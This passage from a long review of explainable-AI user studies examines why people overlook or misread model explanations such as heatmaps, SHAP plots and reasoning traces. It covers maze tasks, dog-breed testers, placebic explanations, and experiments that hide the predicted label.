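On the cost-benefit account, the path should reduce overreliance only if it makes checking much easier. It saves people little work in a small maze, which they can solve almost at a glance, but a lot in a maze of 50 by 50 squares.

| Study | What the researchers varied | People | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
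| 1 | Size of maze; path or no path | 340 | The path makes no difference in small mazes and reduces overreliance in medium and large ones | Confirmed for large mazes; no clear effect in small or medium ones |
| 2 | Highlighted path or the same route in words ("left, up, right") | 340, half of them from study 1 | More overreliance with words | Confirmed in medium and large mazes |
| 3 | How obvious the path made a mistake | 286, of whom 31 were new | None registered | Less overreliance when mistakes were more obvious |
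| 4 | 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct maze | 114 | Less overreliance for 50 cents | Confirmed |
| 5 | Size of maze; path or words | 76 | People value explanations more in harder mazes, and value a path more than words | Confirmed |

The researchers show most overreliance rates only in charts, but their estimates appear to be in log odds, which convert to odds ratios. In large mazes, the odds of accepting a wrong exit were about 5.7 times as high without the path as with it, and about 5.1 times as high with the written route as with the path. The odds were about 2.5 times as high when a correct answer earned 1 cent as when it earned 50.

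Vasconcelos and colleagues also count the result for small mazes as a success, because they had predicted no difference there. But the 95 per cent interval for that ratio runs from about 0.2 to 9, so the path could have had a large effect in either direction. The interval for medium mazes, about 0.7 to 8, is nearly as wide. The study therefore shows that the path helped in large mazes, but not whether it helped more there than in smaller ones.

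In study 3, the most obvious explanation turned the path blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong exit. They had practised with feedback, so they had probably learned that blue meant a mistake. Software that can detect an illegal path could correct the answer itself. Heatmaps don't mark it as a mistake when a classifier relies on a canyon.

The bonus in study 4 could have worked without making anyone read more, because people might have checked the path more carefully or ignored it and solved the maze themselves. The analysis of the bonus did not separate people who had a path from people who didn't. Study 5 measured the value of explanations more directly, by offering people fewer credits for a maze with an explanation than for one without. They gave up about 19 more credits, worth roughly 2 cents, for a highlighted path than for a written route.

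Before the maze studies, the researchers registered two studies in which people answered questions using one or five paragraphs of Wikipedia. They stopped both early because the effects did not look large, and they did not report the figures. They say people can skim five paragraphs easily, so the harder task wasn't hard enough, and they explain the result for the medium mazes the same way. They may be right in both cases, but unless somebody measures effort separately, researchers can explain any failed prediction of this kind by saying the task wasn't hard enough.

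A heatmap rarely lets people verify an answer the way a maze path does, but it takes very little time to look at. At $12 an hour, a five-second glance costs less than 2 cents, well below the 5-cent gain in the invented example. So the cost of looking doesn't explain well why testers would ignore heatmaps. Working out what a heatmap implies about the model could take much longer.

### Looking at a plot and missing the fault

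Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists try to check a model using an explanation tool. The model predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each participant had one of two tools. One was SHAP. The other used a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature that people can plot and inspect. The researchers had planted faults in the data. For 10 per cent of the high earners, they replaced the person's age with 38, the average, which made the predictions spike at that age.

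One question was about the relationship between age and income, so participants had to look at the relevant plot. The researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion, but only four of the 11 showed any. One participant noticed the spike and accepted it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another did more than the task required and ran extra statistical tests, got the same result for age as SHAP, and wrongly concluded that nothing was wrong. The tests used the same damaged data as the model, so they were bound to match.

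Participants noticed an average of 2.5 of the six problems the researchers asked about. They rated their confidence that they understood the plots at 5.6 out of 7, so most of them would have seen no reason to read more carefully.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience, using the same data, models and tools. Only 5.6 per cent could accurately say what the scores meant in plots explaining a single prediction, and 1.9 per cent could do so for each of the other two types of plot. But a person can spot a fault without being able to define the scores. One respondent rightly asked what was happening with the 37- and 38-year-olds.

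The survey also asked how ready the model was for deployment, much as the dog-breed studies did. About two thirds of respondents rated it on the favourable side of the scale. Most based this on intuition from their past experience, and one explained that the performance figures seemed good. The survey included no sound model for comparison, so we don't know whether respondents would have rated one higher.

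About half of the respondents saw scrambled explanations, in which the researchers swapped the feature names so that the least important features appeared the most important. These respondents were less confident that the model was reasonable, but the researchers found no difference in how ready they thought it was for deployment. They apparently noticed that something was odd but did not let it affect their judgment about deployment.

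The survey provides some evidence that effort isn't the main obstacle. People who used the additive model reported less mental effort than SHAP users and read the plots more accurately, but their deployment ratings were no different. If effort had kept people from using the explanations, the easier tool should have led more of them to doubt the model. Deployment ratings were lower among people who read the plots more accurately, and also among those with more machine-learning experience. These correlations were exploratory and don't show that teaching people to read the plots would make them more critical.

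However, respondents received the same $20 gift card whatever verdict they gave, so they had no financial reason to look for faults. Some may have been able to interpret the plots but unwilling to spend the time. The 11 people the researchers watched are better evidence that people can't interpret explanations, because they were looking at the right plot and answering questions about it.

### Explanations without content

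The mere presence of an explanation may reassure some people. One of the 11 data scientists reasoned that SHAP was a publicly available tool and so "must be doing something right". An experiment at a library photocopier inspired *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019). When someone asked to go first with a few pages, 60 per cent of people agreed if the person gave no reason, 94 per cent if the person said they were in a rush, and 93 per cent if the person gave the empty reason "because I have to make copies".

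Eiband and colleagues had 30 people use a diet app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who disliked salad. Ten saw no explanations, ten saw real ones, and ten saw empty ones such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." For lunch, the app recommended a salad and offered two alternatives.

| | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
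| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Chose the salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The difference in trust is striking even with so few people. The salad choices are weaker evidence, since chance alone would produce a gap as large as 0 against 4 about 9 per cent of the time. The empty explanations also contained some information. According to one, people would get the best result with the recommended meal "since it was calculated by the algorithm". The reason is worthless, but all four people who chose the salad in that group said they wanted the best result for the mother, so they may have read the claim and believed it.

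Other studies suggest that an explanation reassures people only if it looks sensible. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019), people who used an image classifier significantly underestimated its accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. In *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues), people judged whether songs had won or lost at the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave bogus explanations, which were meant to sound plausible without reflecting how it had reached its answer. In the survey of data scientists, the scrambled plots also lowered confidence in the model.

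How to get testers to use explanations depends on why they ignore them. Higher pay or a shorter explanation could help a tester who is unwilling to read. A tester who can't interpret the plots would need training. These measures might not help a tester who takes the presence of a heatmap as a good sign and so sees no reason to examine it.

### Clicks, glances and reading times

Few studies measure directly whether people read explanations. *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics* (2024) does, for people who received hints from a tutoring program and could see an explanation of why it had given them. Of the 16 people who had to open the explanation themselves, 7 did. Another group saw its first page automatically, and eye tracking showed that they paid it about as much attention as the people who had chosen to open it. A click takes about a second, so those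 who didn't open the explanation probably expected little from it or hadn't noticed that it was available.

In their study of university students' results, Spillner and colleagues found little sign that hurrying made people less accurate. Final answers that took less than two seconds were right 75.1 per cent of the time, compared with 66.8 per cent for those that took more than twenty. Harder cases probably took longer, so this doesn't mean that reading explanations made people less accurate. Long explanations didn't put everyone off, since people took about four times as long over their final answer with a written explanation as with none, and 3.2 times as long with a bar chart.

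Reading an explanation can also take time away from other checks. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, the median share of fixations on the shift plan fell from 71.2 to 63.5 per cent when the advice came with an explanation. The researchers suggest that people had less need to check the plan by eye, but the explanation may instead have distracted them, as the coefficients may have in the apartment study.

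All of these people were using a system to help them make decisions or learn. No study seems to have recorded gaze, reading time or clicks while people judged whether a model was faulty. For that task, we have only what participants said and what researchers saw them do.

Explanations from language models can take much longer to read than a heatmap. Some of these models generate a reasoning trace, a long text in which they work towards an answer. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), 100 people each rated one of four types of trace. Raw traces from the model DeepSeek R1 scored 3.46 out of 5 for comprehensibility, while summaries and the other two types scored between 4.27 and 4.56. The researchers asked everyone to rate a trace, so the scores don't show how many would have read one otherwise.

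The task in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) was closer to debugging, because participants looked for errors in the model's reasoning. Many complained that the traces were long, repetitive and badly organised. Some concentrated on the initial plan, and others on key assumptions or passages where the model repeated itself, so they could easily have missed errors elsewhere. In *ReTrace* (2025), people given raw traces looked for the answer and checked it. With a visual display of the same kind of reasoning, people also examined the model's strategy and picked out redundant steps. This fits the cost-benefit account, since people looked beyond the answer when the reasoning was easier to follow, but the evidence comes from the developers of the display.

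Language models can also cite sources. Spillner and colleagues say that, in their experience, people often take into account that a source is there but pay less attention to what it contains. That would resemble the effect of the diet app's empty explanations, but none of these studies counted how often people opened a source or checked whether it supported the answer.

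## How the question put to participants steers them to labels or reasons

People may also judge a model without using its explanations because the task doesn't call for them. Adebayo and colleagues asked participants whether a dog-breed classifier was ready to be sold. Customers would buy it for its labels, so a tester could reasonably consider only whether it named the right breed. If participants had been asked why the model chose "beagle", they would have had to look at the heatmap.

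### When a heatmap is worth nothing to the tester

*Explanations are a Means to an End* describes a decision task by the actions a person can take, the possible states of the world, the probability of each state beforehand, and a score for each combination of action and state. The value of a piece of information is the best average score anyone could get with it minus the best average score without it.

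In the previous section's invented example, 20 per cent of the models were faulty, and reading the explanations would expose half of those. Suppose the faulty models rely on the background. If the company scores testers by how well the models they approve label more photographs with the same backgrounds, the faulty models count as good. A tester who approves every model is then always right, while one who rejects the models whose heatmaps reveal a fault is right 90 per cent of the time. If the company scores testers on photographs with new backgrounds, approving every model is right 80 per cent of the time, and reading the heatmaps raises this to 90. Testers see the same photographs, labels and heatmaps in both cases.

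The phrase "ready to be sold" doesn't settle what score the model should get, because it doesn't specify where customers will photograph their dogs. Other parts of the task can also lead testers to focus on the labels or the reasons.

| Part of the task | Favours the labels | Favours the reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Role | A tester who approves products for customers | An investigator who has to find out how the model tells breeds apart |
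| Question | Is it ready to be sold? | What is it using, and will that work elsewhere? |
| Photographs | Some have obviously wrong labels | All have correct labels, whether the model is sound or faulty |
| Accuracy figure | 99.1 per cent on the usual test photographs | None, or one for photographs with new backgrounds |
| Answers | A rating and a single reason | A marked region, a named feature and a forecast |
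| Pay | A bonus if the model does well on the usual test | A bonus if the forecast for new backgrounds is right |

A version of the sale question that called for judging the model's reasons might read:

> The company wants to sell this classifier to dog owners in other countries. The classifier labelled all of these photographs correctly. Mark the part of each photograph that you think it relied on. Would you expect it to name the breed correctly if the owner photographed the same dog at home? Why? You will earn a dollar if your forecast is right.

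This wording hints that something may be wrong, so researchers would have to use it for sound models too. Otherwise, a tester who rejected every model because of the hint would seem good at spotting flawed ones.

The choice of photographs also affects whether people read the explanations. Spillner and colleagues had assumed that participants would look at every explanation with equal care. They now think attention depends on how surprising the model's suggestion is, so an explanation's content may only matter when the suggestion differs from a person's first instinct. A spurious model's labels are correct and don't surprise people, so they have little reason to read the heatmap, even though it is the only evidence of the fault.

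Idahl and colleagues point out that studies also tend to show people only inputs that contain the fault. In their film-review example, someone reading four random reviews would have at most a 13 per cent chance of seeing the word that misled the model, and someone reading 20 would have about a 50 per cent chance.

### Four set-ups for debugging studies

Idahl and colleagues also list four ways researchers have tested whether explanations help with debugging. The last column below follows from what each task requires and is not part of their list.

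| Set-up | What the participant does | Could they succeed from labels alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Identify and trust | Says what is wrong with a faulty model's reasoning, and whether they trust it | Yes, if the examples include revealing mistakes |
| Model comparison | Chooses between two models with similar measured performance, one of them faulty | No, apart from lucky guesses |
| Identify and improve | Suggests changes to the input features, or corrects the explanations, before researchers retrain the model | Rarely |
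| Data contamination | Looks for training examples that the researchers have corrupted | Yes, if the corruption is a wrong training label that they can recognise |

The wolf-and-husky experiment used the first set-up, and 12 of its 27 students named the snow after seeing only the labels and photographs. The trust question is even easier to get right, because every participant sees a faulty model, so anyone suspicious by nature will answer correctly.

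When participants compare models, the models' labels are about equally good, so participants can't use them to identify the faulty model. The labels can even mislead them, as with the messages about religion, where the worse classifier had the higher test accuracy.

In the third set-up, researchers measure how much the model's test performance improves. Someone without explanations might still guess from the raw data that an email header is a bad clue to a writer's religion. The choice of test data matters because if they contain the same spurious signal, removing it will lower the score, and a participant who found the fault will seem to have made the model worse.

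Researchers use the fourth set-up to evaluate explanations that consist of training examples. In one study, researchers flipped the labels of 10 per cent of the training data. A person could find these errors without the model by checking every example against its label, so an explanation mainly saves time by suggesting where to look. If the researchers had added a spurious signal instead, every training label would have been right, and checking the labels would have revealed nothing.

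The 2020 dog-breed study is closest to the first set-up, but its participants did not have to name the fault. They could succeed using labels alone in every faulty condition except the one with spurious backgrounds.

### A stated accuracy and a short run of predictions

An accuracy figure sums up a model's labels in one number, and people respond to it. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, had 1,994 online workers predict whether people at speed-dating events would want to see their dates again. After each answer, the workers saw a model's prediction and could change their own. Some workers read that the model had been right for 60, 70, 90 or 95 per cent of a large data set, and others got no figure. Everyone saw the same predictions from the model. After 20 cases, the workers learned their own accuracy and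 the model's, which was 80 per cent.

Before this feedback, workers who had read that the model was 90 or 95 per cent accurate generally switched to its answer more often than those who had read a lower figure or none. The stated accuracy explained 6.1 per cent of the variation in switching before the feedback and 1.4 per cent afterwards.

In a second experiment, 757 people were told that the model was 60 or 90 per cent accurate. The stated accuracy still mattered after people learned that the model had been right every time, but had no clear effect after they learned that it had been right only 55 per cent of the time. A third experiment, with 1,042 people, varied the model's accuracy in the first half and kept its predictions the same in the second. People followed the model more in the second half if it had been more accurate in the first, whether the stated accuracy was 50 or 90 per cent.

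Yin and colleagues caution that a model's accuracy on a few predictions may not be a good guide to its average performance. A model that gets 16 out of 20 right could plausibly have a true accuracy anywhere from about 58 to 92 per cent, and the dog-breed testers saw only four photographs per model.

In the first experiment, even people who had read that the model was 95 per cent accurate followed it more after the feedback showed that it had been right only 80 per cent of the time. Yin and colleagues think people were comparing the model with themselves, since only 68 of the 1,994 had matched or beaten it. If so, the same correct breed predictions might impress a tester who can't tell a beagle from a basset hound more than one who can.

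Some workers in the first experiment could earn 10 cents for each correct answer, up to $4 on top of a flat $1.50. The bonus had no detectable effect on how often they followed the model, but a larger bonus reduced overreliance in the maze study. A person can solve a maze by trying harder, but extra effort may not help much in predicting whether someone wants a second date.

None of these workers saw an explanation or judged whether the model was faulty. The experiments show that accuracy figures influence people, but not that the figures draw attention away from explanations. For the dog breeds, a stated accuracy would have favoured the spurious model over the sound one.

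### Describing a model and choosing one

In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) asked people both to make decisions about models and to describe them. They recruited 43 people with some machine-learning experience and excluded one who had misunderstood the directions. The other 42 did two tasks in one of seven settings, with about six people in each. One setting had no explanations. The other six showed heatmaps from SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM or an artificial "oracle" designed to give away the answer, either only with the training examples or throughout.

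In the first task, model selection, people compared two models that were supposed to detect trains and buses. The researchers had trained one on correctly labelled pictures and the other on pictures of cars, vans and trucks labelled as trains or buses, so the second acted as a car detector. People studied 32 pictures with both models' predictions and confidence. They then answered three questions about which model to deploy at a station, given the kind of error the company most wanted to avoid, and 12 about which model was more likely to be right about a particular picture.

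The second task, counterfactual simulation, used one model. People saw its prediction for a picture and had to say whether the prediction would change if someone blurred a large patch. They had 32 training examples and answered 12 questions.

| Setting | Model selection | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 67.8% | 56.9% |
| SmoothGrad, training only | 80.0% | 65.3% |
| Grad-CAM, training only | 68.6% | 63.1% |
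| Oracle, training only | 72.2% | 54.2% |
| SmoothGrad, throughout | 48.9% | 63.3% |
| Grad-CAM, throughout | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Oracle, throughout | 75.6% | 68.1% |

After a correction for the number of comparisons, no setting differed significantly from the one without explanations. The closest was the setting that used SmoothGrad throughout, in which people did worse at choosing between the models (p = 0.010, threshold 0.0083). Even the oracle did not help significantly, although the difference between the two models' heatmaps always indicated the right answer in model selection. Participants interpreted the oracle in widely varying ways, so many had evidently not worked out its rules.

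The study was too small to show that the oracle is useless. Judging by the reported margins of error, seeing it throughout could have made people anywhere from 5 percentage points worse to 21 points better at model selection. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because the margins seem to have been calculated as if each person's 15 answers came from 15 different people.

Im and colleagues conclude that explanations helped people describe the models, but this is true only of the oracle in model selection. Of the 12 people who saw the oracle, 5 mentioned the false alarms caused by cars and other vehicles, compared with 1 of the 6 who saw no explanation and 3 of the 24 who saw real heatmaps. With so few people, a gap as large as the one between the oracle and no-explanation groups would arise by chance alone more than half the time.

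In counterfactual simulation, people with explanations gave worse descriptions. When the model had found no train or bus in the original picture, blurring made no difference. This was noticed by 5 of the 6 people without explanations, but only 3 of the 24 with real heatmaps and 4 of the 12 with the oracle. The gap between the first two groups is much harder to attribute to chance. Some people who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps wrote instead about the angle of the vehicle or streaks of similar colour. They may have studied each heatmap so closely that they missed a simple pattern in the labels.

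If the oracle did help people describe the models, their choices probably barely improved because knowing that a model mistakes cars for trains doesn't settle which model is more likely to be right about a picture of people on a platform. The researchers suggest that other participants had also noticed the problem with cars but didn't think it was a key part of the model. Knowing about the problem would have helped them decide if the question had been about false alarms in the station car park.

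*Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models* (2022) contains another example of this gap. Participants reported that explanations helped them understand why a forecasting model made large errors, but the explanations had no detectable effect on their trust in the model or their support for using it. Asking only about deployment would have suggested that participants had learned nothing from the explanations. Researchers who want to know whether people understood a fault should therefore ask about it directly, but they can't assume that a tester who describes a fault will also reject the model.

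### The same explanations with a different question

To isolate the effect of the question, researchers would have to give everyone the same material and change only the question. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) came close in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*. They showed people 24 pictures of meals and a simulated AI that assessed whether the fat content was above a certain percentage. In one experiment, with 183 people in the analysis, participants predicted the AI's decision. In another, participants saw the AI's recommendation and made the decision themselves. The explanations in both experiments were either four meals that the AI identified as similar or a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

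People who predicted the AI's decision trusted and preferred the similar meals, while those who made their own decision trusted and preferred the ingredient list. Yet the people making their own decision were better at recognising the AI's mistakes with the similar meals. Buçinca and colleagues argue that a task about the AI forces people to attend to its explanations, whereas people making their own decisions can choose how much to attend to them.

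But the two groups differed in more than the question they were asked. The people predicting the AI's decision also saw the true fat content, and the explanations were worded slightly differently for each group. Neither group judged whether the AI was fit for use.

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have varied only the participants' instructions or goal while keeping the inputs, labels and explanations the same. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) found that participants relied less on an AI if they saw an overview of its supposed values before writing with its help. But everyone had the same writing tasks, so the study didn't test the effect of a different goal. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) notes that the effects of explanations vary in size and direction across tasks and study designs. Comparing separate studies doesn't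 isolate the effect of the question either, because the explanations and participants usually differ too.

### Would a company ask the same question?

The wording of the question about selling the model probably doesn't explain the whole dog-breed result. Adebayo and colleagues told testers to use both the labels and the heatmaps, and testers who saw the spurious model's correct labels mostly gave the heatmap as their reason. So people can use heatmaps to answer such a question. The wording may still have affected how much weight testers gave the heatmaps, and nobody has repeated the study with a question about the model's reasons.

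There is little evidence about how companies decide to release a model. Im and colleagues write that people often choose between models by inspecting their predictions. Yin and colleagues write that decision-makers increasingly get a model they can't look inside, along with a figure for its accuracy. Neither group measured how common these practices are. Yin and colleagues also describe an experiment in which people chose between pairs of hypothetical models. Participants paid most attention to each model's stated accuracy, where it came from and how much data it was trained on. They less often considered how transparent it was or whether its training data suited the job. The bird practitioners, who were free to choose their own tools, also started with the model's error rates.

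If these cases are typical, the question in the dog-breed study was realistic, and the result may reflect what happens in practice. But the result would be a poor guide to what people could do if a company asked them about the model's reasons.

*Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) describes the study closest to real work, in which professional fraud analysts judged past online purchases rather than the model. Their decisions were no better with explanations from three popular methods, including LIME and SHAP, than with the model's prediction alone. In a second experiment, which imitated the task of matching papers to reviewers, most participants found such explanations helpful but made worse decisions with them. They did better with highlights designed for the task, which marked similar passages in the two documents without explaining the model.

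Unlike the dog-breed testers, a company can also photograph dogs in other places and run the model on the new pictures. If the model called a beagle on snow a Great Pyrenees, a tester could reject the model based on the label alone.

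## Hiding the predicted label

If a visible label keeps testers from using the heatmap, researchers can hide it. Some have shown people an explanation without revealing the label, and others have revealed it only after people gave their own answer. In forward simulation, people have to guess the label. With the label hidden, a tester in the canyon example would see the beagle and the heatmap highlighting the rock, but not the word "beagle", and could no longer approve the model for getting the breed right.

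### Hotel reviews with and without the answer

Lai and Tan (2019), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, tested explanations and predicted labels separately and together. Online workers read hotel reviews and decided whether each was genuine or deceptive. The 800 genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor, and paid workers had invented the 800 deceptive ones. The model added up a weight for each word and classified about 87 per cent of the 320 test reviews correctly. Each version of the task had 80 participants, who each judged 20 reviews for 5 cents a review plus 2 cents for every correct answer.

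Some participants saw an explanation without a label. Some of these explanations highlighted the ten words with the largest weights, either in one colour or as a heatmap in shades of blue. Others showed two similar reviews, one genuine and one deceptive. To keep the label hidden, Lai and Tan also had to hide whether a word counted towards "genuine" or "deceptive". A participant could see that "my" had a large weight, but not which label it supported.

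| What people saw | Correct decisions | Followed the model |
|---|---|---|
| Review only | 51.1% | |
| Highlighted words or heatmap, no label | slightly higher (chart only) | |
| Label | 61.9% | chart only |
| Label and similar reviews | 69.7% | chart only |
| Label and heatmap | 72.5% | 78.7% |
| Label and random heatmap | chart only | 73.4% |
| Label and stated accuracy of 87% | 74.6% | chart only |

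People who saw only the review did no better than guessing. Both kinds of highlighting gave a small but statistically significant improvement, but showing similar reviews did not. Lai and Tan suspect that the highlighting might not have helped at all without the three practice reviews. One of these was deceptive and full of highlighted "my"s, and one participant described looking for the same pattern in the test.

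Showing the labels helped much more, and adding a heatmap helped further. But the heatmaps seem to have worked mainly by making people accept the label. The figures in the table imply that people with real heatmaps followed about 79 per cent of the model's correct labels and 74 per cent of its wrong ones, which is not a significant difference. Even random heatmaps made people follow the model more often than they did with the label alone. Real heatmaps had a larger effect, so people weren't responding only to seeing coloured words.

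Lai and Tan also told some people, falsely, that the model was 70, 60 or 50 per cent accurate. People followed the model more when it was described as 50 per cent accurate than when no accuracy was stated, even though 50 per cent is no better than a coin toss. They no longer did so when the researchers added that the model was "correct 5 out of 10 times".

So for someone making a decision with a model that knows much more than they do, the label is more useful than the explanation. Participants who copied every label would have been right 87 per cent of the time. The study is much weaker evidence about debugging, which Lai and Tan explicitly set aside. Participants didn't judge whether the model was faulty and, unlike the dog-breed testers, couldn't recognise a wrong label. The explanations were also hard to use when they didn't show which label each word supported.

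### When people have to guess the label

An explanation can reveal the predicted label. LIME, for example, normally comes with the model's predicted probability, so a person can read off the answer without understanding the model. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, prevented this by explaining one set of examples and testing people on another. They also chose test cases so that the model was right on half of them. A person who always forecast the true answer would therefore score 50 per cent, however accurate the model normally was.

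They tested 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The students predicted how a model would classify film reviews or people's incomes, studied explanations, and then predicted the same cases again. In a second task, counterfactual simulation, the students saw the model's answer for one input and predicted its answer to an edited version of that input.

None of the five kinds of explanation significantly changed forward-simulation accuracy, with effects ranging from a loss of 2.6 percentage points to a gain of 5.7. With both tasks combined, LIME raised accuracy on the income data by 11.3 points from about 71 per cent. Explanations that compared the input with a typical training example raised accuracy in counterfactual simulation by 9.5 points from about 63 per cent. Only these two of the 20 overlapping comparisons were significant, and chance alone would produce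 about one. The margins of error were around 10 points, so the study could have missed useful effects. The students' ratings of the explanations did not predict whether they would answer correctly.

The test cases in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* also included many mistakes. Alqaraawi and colleagues had 64 people with a technical background predict whether an image classifier would find a cat or a horse in each of 14 pictures. For each picture, they could study 12 similar examples with the classifier's results, and half of them also saw heatmaps for those examples. Participants who saw heatmaps predicted 60.7 per cent of the results correctly, compared with 55.1 per cent for those who did not (p = 0.045).

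People correctly forecast 79.4 per cent of the results when the classifier had reported an animal that was there, 46.9 per cent when it had reported one that wasn't, and 36.7 per cent when it had missed one. They expected it to be right about 67.3 per cent of the pictures, but it was right about 42.9 per cent, even though half of the examples had shown it making mistakes. People who know what is in a picture apparently tend to assume that the classifier will identify it correctly. Hiding the word "beagle" from a tester who recognises beagles may therefore achieve little, because the tester may assume that the classifier predicted "beagle" and judge the heatmap accordingly.

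The heatmaps did change what people noticed. Among participants who saw heatmaps, 83.9 per cent of the features they thought the classifier used were things a heatmap could mark, such as legs or an outline, compared with 54.6 per cent among those who saw none. In the horse pictures, people with heatmaps mentioned the background and colour less often.

Telling people that the predicted label is wrong stops them from assuming it is right. In *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, Shen and Huang (2020) gave online workers a photograph and its correct label, said that an algorithm had misidentified it, and asked them to pick the algorithm's answer from five options. Some workers also saw five heatmaps of the photograph. In the first experiment, workers with heatmaps picked the algorithm's answer 73 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent for those without.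 The second experiment used the same 200 photographs in both conditions and separate groups of workers, and the figures were 63 per cent with heatmaps and 73 per cent without.

Heatmaps made errors harder to guess when the algorithm had apparently relied on the surroundings, for instance by answering "shower curtain" for a picture of a bathroom with no curtain in it. In the second experiment, people guessed 41 per cent of these errors with heatmaps and 59 per cent without. This suggests that heatmaps are poor at exposing spurious signals, but the test made such errors easy to guess unaided. The four other options came at random from about a thousand classes, so "shower curtain" was probably the only one that belonged in a bathroom. Three of the five heatmaps blacked out at least half of the picture and may have distracted people from the room as a whole. Only 18 photographs showed this type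 of error.

### Wolves, leaves and foxes

The heatmaps that Colin and colleagues tested on wolves and huskies worked much better. They recruited 1,150 people for that experiment and two others, and analysed the responses of about 240 per experiment after excluding people who had not cooperated. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images and then predicted the classifier's labels for seven new ones, shown without heatmaps so that these could not reveal the answers. In the experiments on wolves and foxes, half of the classifier's labels were wrong.

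The table averages the share of correct predictions over the three rounds.

| Heatmaps during study | Wolves and huskies | Two families of leaves | Two species of fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Unrelated to the classifier | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Gradient | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |
| Integrated Gradients | 71.1% | 83.4% | 58.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
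| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |

SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM were significantly better than no heatmap for the wolves, and the three gradient methods were significantly better than none for the leaves. None of the heatmaps helped with the foxes. Standard scores for how faithfully a heatmap reflects the classifier did not predict which heatmaps would help people.

Colin and colleagues think the difference lies in what people had to learn. For the wolves, the location of the heat was enough, because anyone can recognise snow. For the foxes, people also had to know what the classifier used at that location. The researchers found that heatmaps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. Fel's doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability* (2024), likewise concludes that heatmaps are enough to find biases in simple settings but not in complex ones. Hiding the labels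 would therefore work better for the canyon fault than for a classifier that confuses beagles with basset hounds.

All of these experiments needed human participants. Researchers increasingly use language models instead, and Hong and Roth used both. According to *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), a language model in this role can bypass the explanation, because a capable one may work out the answer of the model being explained from the question alone.

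### An explanation in place of a recommendation

Hiding the label could still make people read the explanation more carefully. In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) measured this by testing what people remembered. Participants chose which of two meals had more fat, protein, fibre or carbohydrate. They answered three questions on each fact (for example, that avocados contain a lot of fat), first without help, then with help, then without help again. If they did better on the last question than on the first, they had probably learned from the explanation.

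The researchers measured improvement as a share of the possible improvement, so going from 50 to 75 per cent correct counts as 0.5. For comparison, the same people answered questions on other facts and learned only whether they were right.

| Help from the simulated AI | People | Gain with the help | Gain afterwards | Gain afterwards with no AI help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation together | 251 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
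| Own answer first, then recommendation and explanation | 268 | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Explanation only | 221 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 |

All three designs helped people while the help was on the screen, but people learned from the explanation only when it came without a recommendation. A replication with new volunteers gave the same result. Delaying the recommendation until people had answered produced no learning. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people in that experiment may have simply accepted or rejected the recommended answer.

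Each row comes from a separate experiment with a different mix of volunteers and paid workers, so comparisons between rows are less reliable than comparisons within them. Arrows also pointed at the explanation on the explanation-only screen, but at the recommended meal on the other screens. People who enjoy effortful thinking gained more afterwards (0.39) than the rest (0.26).

The simulated AI was always right, so the experiments can't show whether people who read more carefully would catch a bad explanation. Its explanations also nearly gave the answer away. Someone who reads that avocados are a significant source of fat only has to find the avocado, whereas someone who sees a heatmap highlighting a canyon wall can't work out the breed from it. People in the experiments learned about food rather than about the model, which is what a tester would have to learn about.

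### Evidence for and against each answer

Miller goes further in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) by proposing "evaluative AI", in which the system need not recommend an answer. A person picks a hypothesis, and the system supplies evidence for and against it. For the photograph, a user might ask what evidence supports "beagle" and what supports "basset hound".

*From Evidence to Decision* (2024) compared a version of this, in which people explored hypotheses, with a system that gave recommendations and one that gave only explanations. People who explored hypotheses made more accurate decisions than people who received recommendations. They accepted fewer wrong answers but rejected slightly more correct ones. The hypothesis system measured the support for each hypothesis by its weight of evidence, the logarithm of a likelihood ratio.

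People can ignore evidence as easily as they can ignore a heatmap, so it matters whether they ask for it. The interface in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) showed evidence only when the user requested it, so researchers could record what people chose to look at.

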